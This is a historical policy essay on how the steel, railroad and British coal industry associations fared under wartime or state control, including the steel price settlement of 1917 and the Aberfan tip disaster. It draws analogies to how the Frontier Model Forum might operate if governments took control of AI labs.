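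Then the members of the Board left the room so that the steelmakers could settle on prices among themselves. Gary, Schwab and a third executive brought them a list, and the Board took it to Wilson, who announced the prices on September 24. Garrett and colleagues' figures show how they compared with earlier ones:

| Product | Average, 1911–1914 | July 1917 | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, per gross ton | $3.15 | $5.05 | $5.05 |
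| Coke, per net ton | $2.05 | $12 to $13 | $6.00 |
| Pig iron, per gross ton | $14.90 | $52.50 | $33.00 |
| Steel bars, per 100 pounds | $1.31 | $4.50 | $2.90 |
| Steel plates, per 100 pounds | $1.32 | $9.00 | $3.25 |

The cuts were less severe than they look, because most steel was already under contract for less than the July prices and few buyers had ever paid them. Pig iron was selling at $42 a ton on September 20, so the true cut was $9, to $33, which was still more than twice the prewar price. The pig iron committee had been willing to accept $30 if the government fixed coke at $6. The government did fix coke at $6, but still agreed to pay $33 for pig iron. Some furnace owners had objected that they were tied to contracts for expensive coke.

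Steelmakers did less well on plates. Schwab had asked for the equivalent of about $85 a long ton, and the price was fixed at $3.25 per 100 pounds, or about $73 a long ton. A representative of Lukens, a smaller plate maker, had said that plates would cost him $3.45 per 100 pounds if pig iron were $35, so he may have made little or nothing at the fixed price. The terms were better for large companies that made their own iron than for small ones that had to buy it.

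In return for these prices, the companies promised not to cut wages, to charge the public and the Allies the same as the US government, and to keep production at its highest level to date. They roughly kept the last promise, since pig iron output in 1918 was about 2 percent below that of 1917.

The companies did very well out of the agreement. A later Federal Trade Commission study, cited by Cuff and Urofsky, found that U.S. Steel earned more than half a billion dollars after tax during the war. Its return on investment averaged over 15 percent, compared with a proposed limit of 12, and the other companies averaged 24 percent. A price high enough to keep 90 percent of furnaces profitable was bound to bring very large profits to those with the lowest costs. Officials and steelmakers had expected a tax on excess profits to recover the difference, but the government had little experience collecting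 such a tax, and the companies' accounts were in disorder.

It is hard to say how seriously the companies took the threat of a takeover. Time reported that Gary, speaking years later at the institute's annual dinner, said Treasury Secretary William McAdoo had proposed taking over the industry in late 1917 or early 1918, and that steelmakers' protests had stopped him. This is only Gary's claim, but the Board's decision of September 18 shows that the idea was not far-fetched.

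The Board would have struggled to find a law that let it carry out the threat. Section 12 of the Lever Act allowed the president to take over plants that produced "necessaries", but Congress had defined these as food, fuel, fertilizer and the equipment for producing them, which probably left out most steel mills. Other laws allowed the government to requisition some supplies and to place compulsory orders, with penalties for refusal, but Congress had not given those powers to the Board.

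### The institute as spokesman

The old steel committees under the Council of National Defense ceased to exist in October 1917, when the government fixed prices for partly finished steel. The American Iron and Steel Institute, a trade association with no duty to the government, replaced them as the industry's formal spokesman and took over their advisory work.

The Board wanted to deal with the steel companies through an association that could appoint committees, settle the companies' disagreements and commit them to a price. It wanted this even though, according to Garrett and colleagues, many people believed that 17 men controlled the industry and could all meet in one room in Washington. Cuff and Urofsky point out that steelmakers had mostly followed U.S. Steel's prices since 1903, so the government took over an arrangement that already worked. It had to do much more in industries where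 companies didn't already follow one firm's prices.

A government that began giving orders to AI labs could reasonably want a body like the steel institute to deal with. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate because, although it has only six members, they include most of the leading labs. But officials would want to discuss deadlines, prices and computing capacity, none of which the Forum handles now. If it agreed to bargain over them, it would become a full trade association, and members might be less frank with each other about safety if the same people were also negotiating contracts. The steel industry offers no direct evidence on this, because its committees dealt with output and price and did no safety work.

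The role could also favor the Forum's largest members. Gary spoke for every steel company, but he ran the biggest one, and the settlement suited firms like his. Smaller labs would have similar reason to worry if Google or Microsoft dominated the talks with Washington.

### The end of the Board

After the armistice on November 11, 1918, the steel industry tried to keep what it had gained. Two days later a committee from the institute met the Board to discuss how to keep the steel market stable during the return to peacetime production. War orders were about to disappear, and manufacturers in many industries feared that prices would collapse. To prevent this, they would have needed to keep making agreements with their competitors, which the antitrust laws prohibited. The government had been flexible about such agreements during the war, when its own officials took part in the negotiations and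 wanted the steel.

The exemption for business was informal and ended with the war. Wilson let the Board close rather than use it to manage the transition to peace. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the order abolishing it to December 31, 1918, and officials took until July 1919 to wind up its affairs.

An industry committee could exist without the Board, however. The War Department's handbook records what happened to the Board's section and the industry's committee for sulfuric and nitric acid, which manufacturers used in explosives and fertilizers. The section closed on December 31, 1918. The committee belonged to the Chemical Alliance, a private company that firms in the trade had formed during the war. The committee published the last of its 41 weekly bulletins on January 3, 1919, and then stayed on as part of the Alliance to help the industry adjust to peace. It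 had begun in 1917 as a committee of the Council of National Defense, but because it belonged to the industry, it survived both the conflict-of-interest rule and the closure of the agency it had served.

### The Industrial Board and the associations

Early in 1919 the Commerce Department tried to revive some of the wartime cooperation through a new Industrial Board. Buyers were putting off orders because they expected prices to fall. The board planned to get each industry to agree on a lower price that everyone would accept as the bottom, so that customers would start buying again.

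This time the agreements were supposed to reduce prices, but they were still price agreements among competitors, and they could keep prices up if the market would have taken them lower. The plan also needed the government to buy at the agreed prices, and the federal Railroad Administration, which then ran the country's railroads and bought a great deal of steel, refused to pay what the board had settled with the steelmakers. The board also faced objections that its agreements broke the antitrust laws, and it closed within a few months.

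Beede's account shows how much had changed since 1917. The War Industries Board had even less legislation behind it than the food and fuel agencies, yet firms obeyed it because the country was at war and the board could affect their supplies. The Industrial Board had neither advantage. After the emergency, parts of the government wanted different things, and one objection was enough to stop the Industrial Board.

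Trade associations kept growing in number and activity during the 1920s. Manufacturers had learned during the war how useful it was to have a body that could collect figures from rivals and present one position in Washington, though associations had been spreading before 1917 and would probably have kept doing so anyway. The wartime model returned in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Recovery Administration, which lasted until 1935, to fight the Depression through cooperation between government and business. Its first head, Hugh Johnson, had been the Army's representative on the War Industries Board.

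The Board's work on standard sizes was quieter and lasted longer. Its conservation division had pressed manufacturers to make fewer styles and sizes of each product, which saved materials, labor and warehouse space. Herbert Hoover, who became commerce secretary in 1921, continued this work through a division that brought together makers, sellers and users of a product to agree on a shorter list of sizes. The government published the list, and firms followed it voluntarily.

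Hoover's program didn't require price fixing or government power over production, and it was useful to customers as well as manufacturers. That makes it the closest parallel in this history to the Forum's work on comparing practices and publishing methods. The Forum's jailbreak ratings are also a voluntary standard, and a government office could publish them in the Forum's place. Standard sizes survived the Board partly because another department was willing to take them over.

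### How strong was the Board?

The men who ran the Board wrote its first histories, and they were proud of its work. Baruch, who became chairman in March 1918, credited much of the Board's success to voluntary cooperation in his 1921 report. He also thought that businessmen had discovered the benefits of working with their competitors and would resist returning to their old ways. Grosvenor Clarkson, who had been director of the Council of National Defense, went further in *Industrial America in the World War* (1923), describing an industrial dictatorship based on common consent. His book is valuable because he interviewed more than 30 participants, but most of them had good reason to remember the Board as a success.

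Robert Cuff's *The War Industries Board* (1973) is the main challenge to this picture, and the obituary *Robert D. Cuff, 1941–2001* called it probably still the first word on the subject, if not the last. Cuff saw an agency with weak authority that had to improvise and depended on persuading business. Beede largely agrees, writing that Baruch had to negotiate with big industries such as steel and cars, that the armed forces went on setting their own priorities, and that Baker, the secretary of war, disliked the Board and limited its influence. Garrett and colleagues had already admitted in 1920 that the Board's legal powers were limited, although they thought this had hardly hampered it.

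In a 1968 article on the Industrial Board and a later book on the origins of the National Recovery Administration, Robert Himmelberg traced industry's postwar campaign to loosen the antitrust laws. On this reading, the cooperation that Baruch praised was partly a chance for companies to do openly what the law normally forbade, and the Industrial Board was an attempt to keep doing it.

The steel agreement supports Cuff and Himmelberg more than Clarkson, because a dictator would not have left the room while the companies decided their own prices. But the Board's strength varied by industry. Steel was the hardest case, with a few rich companies and a determined leader. A small factory that depended on the Board for coal and railcars probably had much less room to bargain.

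If Cuff is right, the industry committees mattered partly because the government lacked the staff, knowledge and clear legal power to run thousands of companies itself. A government that took control of a handful of AI labs could put its own people inside them and would have less need to ask the Forum what the labs were doing.

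## American railroad associations under federal operation, 1917–1920

The US government took over the railroads at the end of 1917, going further than the War Industries Board had with steel. The companies still owned their property, and the government promised to return it, but for 26 months federal officials ran the trains, bought the supplies and set the fares.

The railroads already had several joint bodies, and federal control affected them very differently. The government replaced the one that had tried to run the trains. The groups that wrote technical rules merged into a larger association, and the industry's explosives inspectors kept working. The government also started its own safety office, which relied heavily on the companies' existing committees.

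### The Railroads' War Board

Railroads had more reason to cooperate than most industries because freight cars often crossed several companies' tracks on one journey. Their operating managers had met since 1872 to agree on timetables, and in 1892 the group became the American Railway Association. It wrote common rules, including charges for customers who were slow to unload a car. *More about American Railway Association*, a library's list of the association's publications, includes a 1916 edition of those rules that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, had tentatively endorsed.

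The Army began working with the association during the troubles on the Mexican border. In late 1915, the quartermaster-general suggested that the association form a committee on military transportation (Dixon 1922, *Railroads and Government*). The arrangement worked well when the state militias mobilized in June 1916, so the association expanded it as war with Germany approached. On April 11, 1917, five days after the declaration of war, nearly 700 railroad executives signed a pledge to run their lines as one continental system, "merging during such period all their merely individual and competitive activities".

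The railroads gave authority over the rail system to five men, who became known as the Railroads' War Board. Fairfax Harrison, the president of the Southern Railway, was chairman, and the other four also ran or helped run large railroads. The board could tell companies how to use their cars and tracks, but each company carried out the instructions itself.

The board achieved a good deal in about eight months. It ordered box cars into a common pool, regardless of owner, and sent trainloads of empty ones where they were needed. It had coal pooled at the ports so that workers did not have to sort it by shipper. Between May and September it cut passenger service by an estimated 25 million train-miles a year. It campaigned for loads 10 percent above a car's marked capacity and persuaded customers at least to fill cars to capacity. By December the railroads had moved almost 1.9 million troops.

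The pledge failed where it meant losing business. Each executive still kept his customers' freight on his own line where he could, because he lost the revenue if he sent it over a rival's emptier tracks, and federal law prohibited the two companies from dividing it. The Justice Department watched the railroads during 1917 and inquired into how far their agreements went. Other officials made the congestion worse by handing out priority tags so freely that at times more than 80 percent of the freight had one.

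On November 24 the board finally ordered the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities, but by then freight was jamming the lines to the Atlantic ports. According to Financial History (2024), the commission told Congress that it should either suspend most of the antitrust laws so that the railroads could operate as one, or take possession of the railroads. President Wilson announced a federal takeover on December 26, using a power that Congress had given him in 1916.

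Dixon thinks the takeover was justified, but he argues that the companies might have handled the traffic fairly well if the government had encouraged them to cooperate. There was no congestion west of Chicago. Money was a harder problem, because the railroads needed new equipment and the government was asking the same investors to buy war loans. Workers also wanted raises that the companies could not easily afford.

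Because the law discouraged railroads from operating as one system, the War Board's record doesn't show that a voluntary body can never run competing companies that way. It is better evidence that pledges are hard to keep when they cost one signatory money and benefit another. AI labs would face this problem if they promised to share scarce computing capacity. The Forum asks much less of its members, because a company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak doesn't lose customers to them by doing so.

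### One employer

When the government took over the railroads, it replaced the War Board with the US Railroad Administration and made Treasury Secretary William McAdoo director general. In his *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918), he counted 2,905 companies, with nearly 400,000 miles of track and 1.7 million workers, although he soon released some of the smallest lines. He divided the system into seven regions and put a railroad executive in charge of each.

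McAdoo said that "no man can serve two masters" and made his regional directors and managers give up any position they held with a railroad company. He told the companies' remaining officers that they had no part in running the trains. The government got rid of the War Board, the industry's committee, but Hale Holden, one of its five members, became regional director for 55,000 miles of railroad in the central West. Robert Lovett of the Union Pacific, who had been in charge of priority shipments, took over the Administration's capital spending.

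The Administration took over many decisions that rival companies had made separately or tried to make together. It chose shorter routes for freight, merged ticket offices, negotiated purchases centrally and ordered standard designs of locomotives and freight cars. When the railroads requested $1.33 billion for improvements, Lovett's division cut the total to $975 million. One reason was that a project could make sense for a single company but not for a system in which every railroad could use the same tracks and yards.

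The railroad companies still existed, and the government owed them rent. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 based the rent on their average operating income in the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace treaty. The companies' officers therefore had a lot to bargain about, which gave the owners a new reason to have a trade association even though the government now ran the trains. They bargained partly through the Association of Railway Executives, the owners' lobbying body, which offered Congress its own plan for the return of the lines.

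Something similar would probably happen if the government ran AI labs but left them in private ownership. Shareholders would want help negotiating compensation and the terms of the labs' return. The Forum doesn't lobby, so unless it changed its rules, they would probably need another organization.

### Ten groups join one association

The railroads still needed technical rules under federal operation, and pooling the cars made those rules more important. The Master Car Builders' Association had been writing such rules since the 1860s so that a car built for one railroad could run behind another's locomotive and a third could repair it. Other groups did similar work on signals, locomotives and supplies.

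In January 1919 ten of these groups joined the American Railway Association as divisions or sections. The car builders went into its Mechanical Division. *More about Association of American Railroads. Mechanical Division*, another library list, includes rules for loading open-top cars that the "former" car builders' association had adopted, so the rules lasted longer than the separate association. A Signal Section published its own proceedings from 1919.

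Nearly all the members now had the same employer, which must have made it easier to merge the groups. But they merged into a private association rather than the Railroad Administration, and engineers and managers who worked for the government continued to meet in an industry body and write its rules. This is a precedent for letting staff of a state-run AI lab sit on the Forum's working groups.

The government also made some of the associations' work more effective by ordering railroads to use it. The United States Railroad Administration's *Material Classification* (1919) states that all railroads under federal control should adopt a system for classifying materials that the Railway Storekeepers' Association had recommended. Previously, an association could only recommend a standard and wait for each company to agree, whereas the government could put it into use everywhere at once.

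The associations did not shrink when the companies got their lines back. About 6,000 people attended the steam railroads' convention at Atlantic City in June 1920, up from about 5,000 a few years earlier. The railway electrical engineers were expected to merge with the Mechanical Division too.

This is encouraging, though not conclusive, for the Forum's work on comparing practices and publishing methods. A coupler that fits every car is useful to every railroad, and a competitor gains little by keeping the design secret. AI labs, however, may not want to describe a safety test in detail if doing so reveals what their next model can do.

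### The Bureau of Explosives

The railroads also had a joint body for dangerous goods. In 1907, after a series of deadly explosions on trains, the American Railway Association set up the Bureau for the Safe Transportation of Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles, known as the Bureau of Explosives. Its first chief inspector, Beverly Dunn, was an Army ordnance officer. The bureau tested explosives, drafted packing rules, and sent inspectors to factories and freight yards to check whether people followed them.

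The bureau could not punish anyone. In 1908 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to make binding rules on transporting explosives, with criminal penalties for violations, and the commission relied heavily on the bureau's expertise. The railroads therefore paid for most of the specialist knowledge behind rules that the government enforced.

This division of labor survived the war, when the railroads carried enormous quantities of munitions, and the bureau remained part of the association during and after federal operation. In 1921 Congress passed a law explicitly allowing the commission to use the bureau's services in carrying out the rules on explosives, which made the bureau's position more secure than it had been before the takeover.

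It was easy to leave alone because it was small, its staff knew things that officials would have taken years to learn, and its work did not interfere with McAdoo's control over trains, wages or spending. Shippers needed it as much as the railroads did, and railroads did not compete for customers on their methods of packing dynamite.

The Forum could have a similar relationship with a government that controlled some of its members. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, could adopt the Forum's jailbreak ratings and ask it to keep them up to date. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities in general, because the skills that let an AI model write a cyberattack are much the same as those that make it useful to paying customers, so labs would have more to lose by pooling what they know than the railroads did by sharing what they knew about explosives.

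### The Safety Section and the accident figures

Railroad work was extremely dangerous. In the first 24 years of its statistics, the Interstate Commerce Commission counted 188,037 deaths on the railroads, or about 7,800 a year, including passengers, workers and people walking on the tracks. In 1910 the Chicago and North Western began organizing safety committees, in which workers and managers looked for hazards together. Other companies copied the idea, but many benefited little.

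The Railroad Administration created a Safety Section in 1918. McAdoo instructed it to supervise safety work on all the lines, using existing safety organizations where it could and suggesting new ones where it could not. Its manager, Hiram Belnap, had previously supervised the commission's safety inspectors. One of its first circulars was *What Railroad Administration expects of different safety organizations* (Belnap, 1918), and another recommended uniform ways to organize and coordinate the work. In effect, the government extended the safety committees to every railroad under its control.

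Although the government had a Safety Section while it ran the railroads, a separate agency still investigated accidents. The Interstate Commerce Commission lost much of its power over freight rates during federal operation, but its accident investigators kept working. In September 1918, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Marshfield, Missouri, killing 12 passengers and three employees. The commission's *Report of the Chief of the Bureau of Safety* (1918) shows that it investigated the collision, as it had investigated accidents when private companies ran the trains.

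The Safety Section's best-known campaign was No-Accident Week, in June 1919. Holden's region had about 327,000 employees. According to the newspaper report *No-Accident Week a Success*, four people died and 96 were injured there during the campaign, compared with nine deaths and 447 injuries in the same period of 1918. Total casualties fell 78 percent. But railroads were competing for a clean record that week, so some workers may not have reported minor injuries, and there were too few deaths to infer much from the decline.

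The annual figures are more useful. The table combines the commission's totals for deaths of all kinds with Dixon's figures on how heavily the railroads used their freight cars.

| Year | Who ran the lines | People killed | Average load per car, in tons | Average miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | The companies | 10,087 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| 1918 | The government | 9,286 | 29.1 | 24.9 |
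| 1919 | The government | About 7,000 | 27.8 | 23.1 |
| 1920 | The government until March 1, then the companies | Slightly fewer than in 1919 | | |

Deaths fell by about 8 percent in 1918, even though traffic was growing. McAdoo reported that the main railroads' freight, measured in ton-miles, was 8.9 percent higher in April 1918 than a year earlier. But in July 1918, a collision between two passenger trains near Nashville killed about 100 people, in one of the worst railroad accidents in US history.

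The fall of about 25 percent in 1919 was much bigger, but the railroads also carried less traffic that year. If the share of cars running empty stayed the same, Dixon's figures imply that each car did about 11 percent less work than in 1918. Lower traffic could account for some of the improvement, perhaps almost half. *Death Toll of Railroads Less*, a newspaper summary of the commission's figures, reports that the number of trespassers killed was also unusually low. Safety committees in railroad shops and yards could have done little to prevent those deaths.

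The best check on whether federal operation made the difference to safety is 1920, when private companies ran the lines for ten months. Freight traffic recovered strongly that year, yet fewer people died than in any year since 1898. *Fatal Accidents Fewer on United States Roads*, another newspaper report, gives one passenger killed for every 4.5 million carried safely in 1919 and one for every 5.7 million in 1920. If safety had depended on government control, the figures should have got worse.

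The Safety Section may still have helped, because the companies inherited the committees it had promoted. The newspaper's analysis came from a committee of the American Railway Association, which credited safety education by railroad officers, employees, the public and the press. The association had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it did take over the work and soon had its own safety section, which ran national campaigns on the dangers of road crossings.

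### After March 1920

Few people in Washington wanted to return to the prewar system unchanged. McAdoo had asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, and the railroad unions supported the Plumb Plan, under which the government would have bought the lines. Congress rejected both, and the companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. Dixon concluded that federal operation was necessary and on the whole successful in its first year, but unsatisfactory in its second because everyone was waiting for it to end.

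The Transportation Act of 1920 dealt with some of the problems that had defeated the War Board. It let railroads divide traffic or earnings with each other if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and it let the commission direct how they used their cars in an emergency. In normal times, the American Railway Association handled the distribution of cars between companies.

The companies' rivalry returned as well. Time reported in 1934 that neither the American Railway Association nor the Association of Railway Executives was strong enough to keep the big railroads united on long-term policy. The 150 largest companies voted to merge the two into the Association of American Railroads, which still exists. The Bureau of Explosives moved into the new association, which put the industry's safety inspectors and its lobbyists in the same organization.

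At least one merger made under federal control outlasted it, despite the promise to return the railroads. In 1918, McAdoo combined the four main express companies, which carried parcels and valuables by train, into one company. The arrangement was supposed to apply only while the government ran the railroads, but the four never separated again, and their successor stayed in business until 1975.

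## British coal after 1947: the owners' association and the safety institutions

Unlike the US government, which promised to return the railroads to their owners, Britain bought its coal mines for good in 1947. It put nearly all of them under one employer, the National Coal Board, which makes coal the closest of these cases to a merged national program of AI labs. The owners' national body, the Mining Association of Great Britain, lost most of its work when its members lost their mines, and it closed in 1954. The institutions that dealt with explosions, inspection and rescue mostly continued, with state funding. Neither the companies nor the Board made anyone responsible for the safety of the waste heaps above ground, and in 1966 a heap slid onto the village of Aberfan and killed 144 people.

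### One owner for 1,400 mines

The coal industry had done badly between the wars, and the government had controlled it during the Second World War. Museum Wales' *The National Coal Board in South Wales* (2008) calls nationalization almost inevitable once Labour won the 1945 election.

Under the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946*, the minister of fuel and power appointed the National Coal Board's chairman and eight other members and could give them general directions in the national interest. Nobody else could mine coal in Great Britain without a license from the Board. The Board could grant one only for very small mines (about 30 people or fewer underground) and for coal of little value mixed with other minerals. Parliament also required the Board to look after its workers' safety and to cover its costs over an average of good and bad years.

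On January 1, 1947, at least 800 private undertakings handed over their collieries to the National Coal Board, according to the Grace's Guide entry *National Coal Board*. The Board acquired over 1,400 mines, 140,000 miners' houses, 225,000 acres of farmland, a holiday camp and a cycle track.

### The Mining Association's last job

Mine owners set up the Mining Association in 1854 to deal with legislation that might affect them. According to the National Archives' *Mining Association of Great Britain*, it helped settle wages and hours, published a trade newspaper, ran a mining college and schools, and commissioned research into why coal dust explodes and how to prevent it. It was mainly a trade association that did a little safety work. Some district associations were openly hostile to safety rules, and the South Wales owners fought both new safety rules and wage increases.

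The owners had defeated nationalization once before, in 1919. That year the chairman of a royal commission, Sir John Sankey, recommended public ownership. A few owners were willing to sell at the right price, but the association opposed the plan and the government dropped it. After 1945 the association had no chance of stopping nationalization, so it concentrated on how much the state would pay.

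The two sides disagreed so badly that the minister, Emanuel Shinwell, wrote a memorandum (reproduced by History Commons) proposing to delay the bill until an arbitration tribunal had ruled. They eventually agreed on a tribunal and its terms of reference, and Parliament wrote the agreement into section 10 of the Act. An owners' association therefore helped decide how the state would value its members' property. The tribunal valued the assets used in mining coal at about £165 million in total.

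A Central Valuation Board then divided the total among the coal districts, and a board in each district valued the companies there. If a district's share was £8 million and its companies were valued at £10 million in total, a company valued at £1 million would receive £800,000, plus the separately assessed value of anything it had used for other purposes.

Under this formula, the owners shared an interest in a high total. Once the tribunal had fixed the total, a higher valuation for one company meant less money for its neighbors, and an association representing all of them could hardly take sides. That is probably one reason the Mining Association had so little to do in its last years.

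The payments took years. The Central Valuation Board did not recommend how to divide the money between districts until February 1949, and Museum Wales' *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act, 1946, report*, the eighth in its series, was still an interim report on the settlement in May 1956. By then the association had dissolved itself, on September 23, 1954, and the South Wales owners' association had followed in 1955.

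The owners' association had lost its other work much earlier. The Act required the Board to negotiate wages directly with the unions and wound up the schemes through which owners had jointly sold their coal. The small licensed mines stayed private, but they could not have supported a national association of that size. The steelmakers' federation survived its industry's first nationalization, partly because the steel companies still existed as separate firms. In 1991, as the government prepared to sell the coal mines, private producers formed a new confederation, which lasted until 2017.

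The Forum has no wage bargaining role to lose, but a program that took in all six labs would leave it without working members, as happened to the Mining Association.

### Who ran and paid for safety

Owners had never controlled most of the safety work in British mines, which made it easier for the state to take over the rest. The main institutions fared as follows:

| Institution | Before 1947 | After 1947 |
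|---|---|---|
| Mines inspectorate | A government department ran it, at public expense | No change |
| Safety research stations | A board appointed by the government ran them, mostly with money from the Miners' Welfare Fund | The ministry ran them and Parliament paid |
| Rescue stations | Mine owners ran and paid for them | The Coal Board ran them as a national service |
| Research associations for coal use, coke and tar | Firms in the industries concerned supported them | The Coal Board supported them |

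The inspectorate belonged to the Ministry of Fuel and Power, whose health and safety staff investigated accidents and tested safety lamps, explosives and rescue apparatus. In July 1947 a member of Parliament asked how one of the ministry's health branches related to its counterpart at the Coal Board. The minister's reply in Hansard (1947), the official record of debates, showed that the ministry was keeping its own medical officers and its own power to inspect. The operator and the inspector were now separate public bodies, but both answered to the same minister, who was responsible for the Board's success as well as its safety.

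The research stations changed more. The government had built a testing station at Eskmeals, on the Cumberland coast, in 1911–12 to study explosions. In 1921 it appointed a board, soon renamed the Safety in Mines Research Board, to run this research. The board opened larger stations at Buxton in 1927 and Sheffield in 1928. Most of the money came from the Miners' Welfare Fund, which mine owners paid into according to how much coal they produced.

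The National Archives' *Records of the Chief Scientist's Division and predecessors* shows that the state began gradually taking over the cost of safety research in 1943, before nationalization. The 1946 Act completed the change by making this research the minister's duty, rather than the Coal Board's, and having Parliament pay for it. The Board, which dug the coal, would therefore have no power to cancel research that embarrassed it.

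The ministry wound up the Research Board in June 1947, but it kept the stations open and continued the Board's numbering of the annual reports. Hansard (1969) records 384 staff at the two sites at the start of that year, and a net cost to the ministry of £760,000. In 1975 the stations moved to the new Health and Safety Executive, which was not responsible for producing coal. The laboratory at Buxton is a direct successor of the 1920s station, according to Buxton Civic Association's *Health & Safety Laboratory*.

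The research associations are the more interesting precedent for the Forum because, like the Forum, they had members. In December 1949 the minister, Hugh Gaitskell, listed three that the Coal Board was supporting, for the use of coal, for coal tar and for coke (Hansard (1949)). The Board did most of its research at its own new establishment but still funded the associations. A state monopoly can evidently belong to an industry's research body without destroying it. However, these bodies studied ways to burn and process coal, which a government had little reason to keep secret.

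Mine rescue is the clearest case of a service that passed from the owners to the Board. The law had required owners to provide for trained rescue teams since before the First World War, and several collieries often shared a station. The Board's headquarters ran the stations as one national service, according to the Science Museum Group's *National Coal Board*. A rescue team is useful to every mine and gives none an advantage over the others, so nobody had much reason to object to the change.

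### Deaths before and after

In the late 1930s, accidents killed roughly 800 of the nearly 800,000 workers in British coal mines each year, or about one in a thousand. The Conservative MP Claude Lancaster (1967) told the Commons that 160 had died in 1966, the lowest number up to then. The workforce had shrunk to somewhere over 400,000, so the death rate was about one in 2,700, more than 60 percent lower than in the late 1930s.

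Nationalization does not explain all of this improvement. Deaths had already fallen to about 550 by 1946, the owners' last year, and they rose in 1947, when an explosion at Whitehaven killed 104 men. Disasters at Creswell in 1950 and Easington in 1951 killed 80 and 83 more. Some of the later improvement came from closing hundreds of old pits, and some from the Mines and Quarries Act of 1954, which Parliament could have imposed on private owners too. The death rate also fell over these years in the United States, where the mines stayed private.

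The strongest argument for public ownership is financial. In the 1950s the Board imported several kinds of American and Canadian cutting machine for trials, and the National Coal Mining Museum's *By the People* (2024) argues that private owners could never have afforded to test so many. The Board also replaced informal teaching at the coalface with organized training for new recruits. Machines meant fewer men had to work at the face, where the roof was most likely to fall. Private companies would probably have bought some of the same machines eventually, so the Board may have brought the gains forward rather than created them.

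Another weakness of the figure of 160 is that it almost certainly leaves out all 144 people who died at Aberfan in 1966. By the official measure, that was the safest year British mining had yet had. Lancaster pointed out in the same speech that the 1954 Act did not require anyone to report the disaster, because it killed no colliery workers.

### Aberfan

Coal mining produces a great deal of waste rock. Most British pits dumped it on flat ground, but those in the narrow valleys of South Wales often tipped it on the mountainsides. The Merthyr Vale colliery had built a series of these tips above Aberfan. The seventh stood about 500 feet above the village, on top of springs that appeared on the Ordnance Survey map.

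Water from the springs turned the waste to liquid. At 9:15 a.m. on October 21, 1966, about 100,000 tons of it ran down the mountain, buried a farm and engulfed Pantglas Junior School, where it killed 109 children and five teachers. The political scientist Iain McLean notes in *Aberfan* that the Coal Board's chairman, Lord Robens, arrived 36 hours later and blamed an unknown spring, and that villagers who had known the spring all their lives contradicted him at once.

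A tribunal under Lord Justice Edmund Davies heard 136 witnesses and published its report in August 1967. *Aberfan remembered* (2016) reproduces its main findings. The tribunal blamed the Coal Board's headquarters, its regional division and certain individuals, and found that the basic cause was a "total absence of tipping policy".

The Board had no rules about where a tip could go, who should survey the ground first, how to drain the tip, or who should inspect it afterwards. Staff had picked the site for tip 7 without investigating it. McLean describes a feud between the area's civil and mechanical engineers, neither of whom had inspected the tip, although the mechanical engineer claimed he had. On the 74th day of hearings, the Board's lawyer conceded that a proper investigation of the site would have prevented the disaster, and that the Board had never told anyone to carry one out.

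There had been many warnings. Another Aberfan tip slid in 1944. Tip 7 itself slid in 1963, and workers filled the hole with more waste. Merthyr council's engineer wrote to the Board in 1963 about the danger from slurry behind the schools, and in 1964 a councillor said the tip could threaten the whole school if it moved. Two witnesses, using a dead tree on the mountainside as a reference point, judged that the foot of the tip had crept forward 20 to 30 feet in the six months before the disaster.

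At the inquiry, the Board denied for weeks that the 1963 slide had happened, and gave way only when its own expert accepted what an aerial photograph showed. McLean found in government archives opened in 1997 that the Board had privately accepted liability before the hearings began. Robens offered to resign, but he helped write the letter in which the minister, Richard Marsh, refused. The landslide specialist Dave Petley (2016) adds in *Aberfan* that the Board did not dismiss or demote any employee, and nobody faced prosecution.

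### What the inspectors were not asked to inspect

The tribunal also found that neither the law nor the mines inspectorate had given the Board any guidance on tips. The only laws on tips that the tribunal knew of were in South Africa and part of West Germany.

Inspectors had driven past the Aberfan tips for years. McLean thinks they missed the bulges and the seeping water because most had risen through an industry that saw underground work as the skilled and dangerous work. Lower-paid men worked on the tips, at the surface. The tribunal compared such witnesses to "moles being asked about the habits of birds".

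Marsh admitted to the Commons in October 1967 that the law had not required a mine to report a tip slide or keep a plan of its tips (Hansard 1967). He also blamed Parliament, because it had passed the 1954 Act with this gap and nobody had written a letter or asked a parliamentary question about tip slides. He ordered mines to report any tip movement immediately, starting on November 1 that year.

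The Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act of 1969 did the rest. Marsh had set out its main points in the same debate:

- owners had to keep active tips stable, and failing to do so became a crime;
- they had to keep up-to-date plans of their tips and the ground beneath them;
- inspectors could order tests and repairs;
- local councils could deal with abandoned tips, with government grants to help them.

The government set up a National Tip Safety Committee to advise ministers. Old tips can still slide, as one did at Tylorstown in 2020, though nobody was hurt.

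The 1969 Act applied to mines and quarries regardless of who owned them. It would have regulated 800 private companies just as well, and Parliament could have passed it in 1939.

### Would rival companies have done better?

Private companies owned the tips when the first warnings came. In 1935 a tip slid at Cwmaman and stopped beside the last house in a terrace. The tribunal's account of earlier near misses omits this slide, according to the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2020). In December 1939 about 180,000 tons slid across the main road at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan. That tip belonged to Powell Duffryn, a large coal company, and it was only luck that nobody was on that stretch of road.

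A Powell Duffryn engineer wrote a memorandum about the danger that same month. The tribunal thought it "full of common-sense" and concluded that there would probably have been no disaster in 1966 if anyone had followed it. The company produced a detailed report on the slide, with photographs, but Archives Hub's *Professor J. N. Hutchinson* lists a copy as very rare, so it probably did not circulate widely. The companies had a national association with research interests, but the warning does not seem to have spread through it.

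Nationalization should have solved this problem, because the mines no longer had competitors to keep secrets from. The memorandum reached the Coal Board through one of Powell Duffryn's chief engineers, who had given a copy to his son, Clifford Jones. Jones became the mechanical engineer for the Board's South Western Division, which covered Aberfan, but the copy lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. According to a newspaper in the Papers Past archive, a lawyer asked at the opening of the inquiry what anyone had done about a 1965 report in which a Coal Board engineer called for a detailed examination of every tip in the area.

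On this evidence, rival companies would not have been more likely to see the danger, since they had the same accidents and no better policy. The Board had the warning in the right office and did nothing, so merging AI labs would not guarantee that one team's warning reached another, and someone would still need the job of passing it on.

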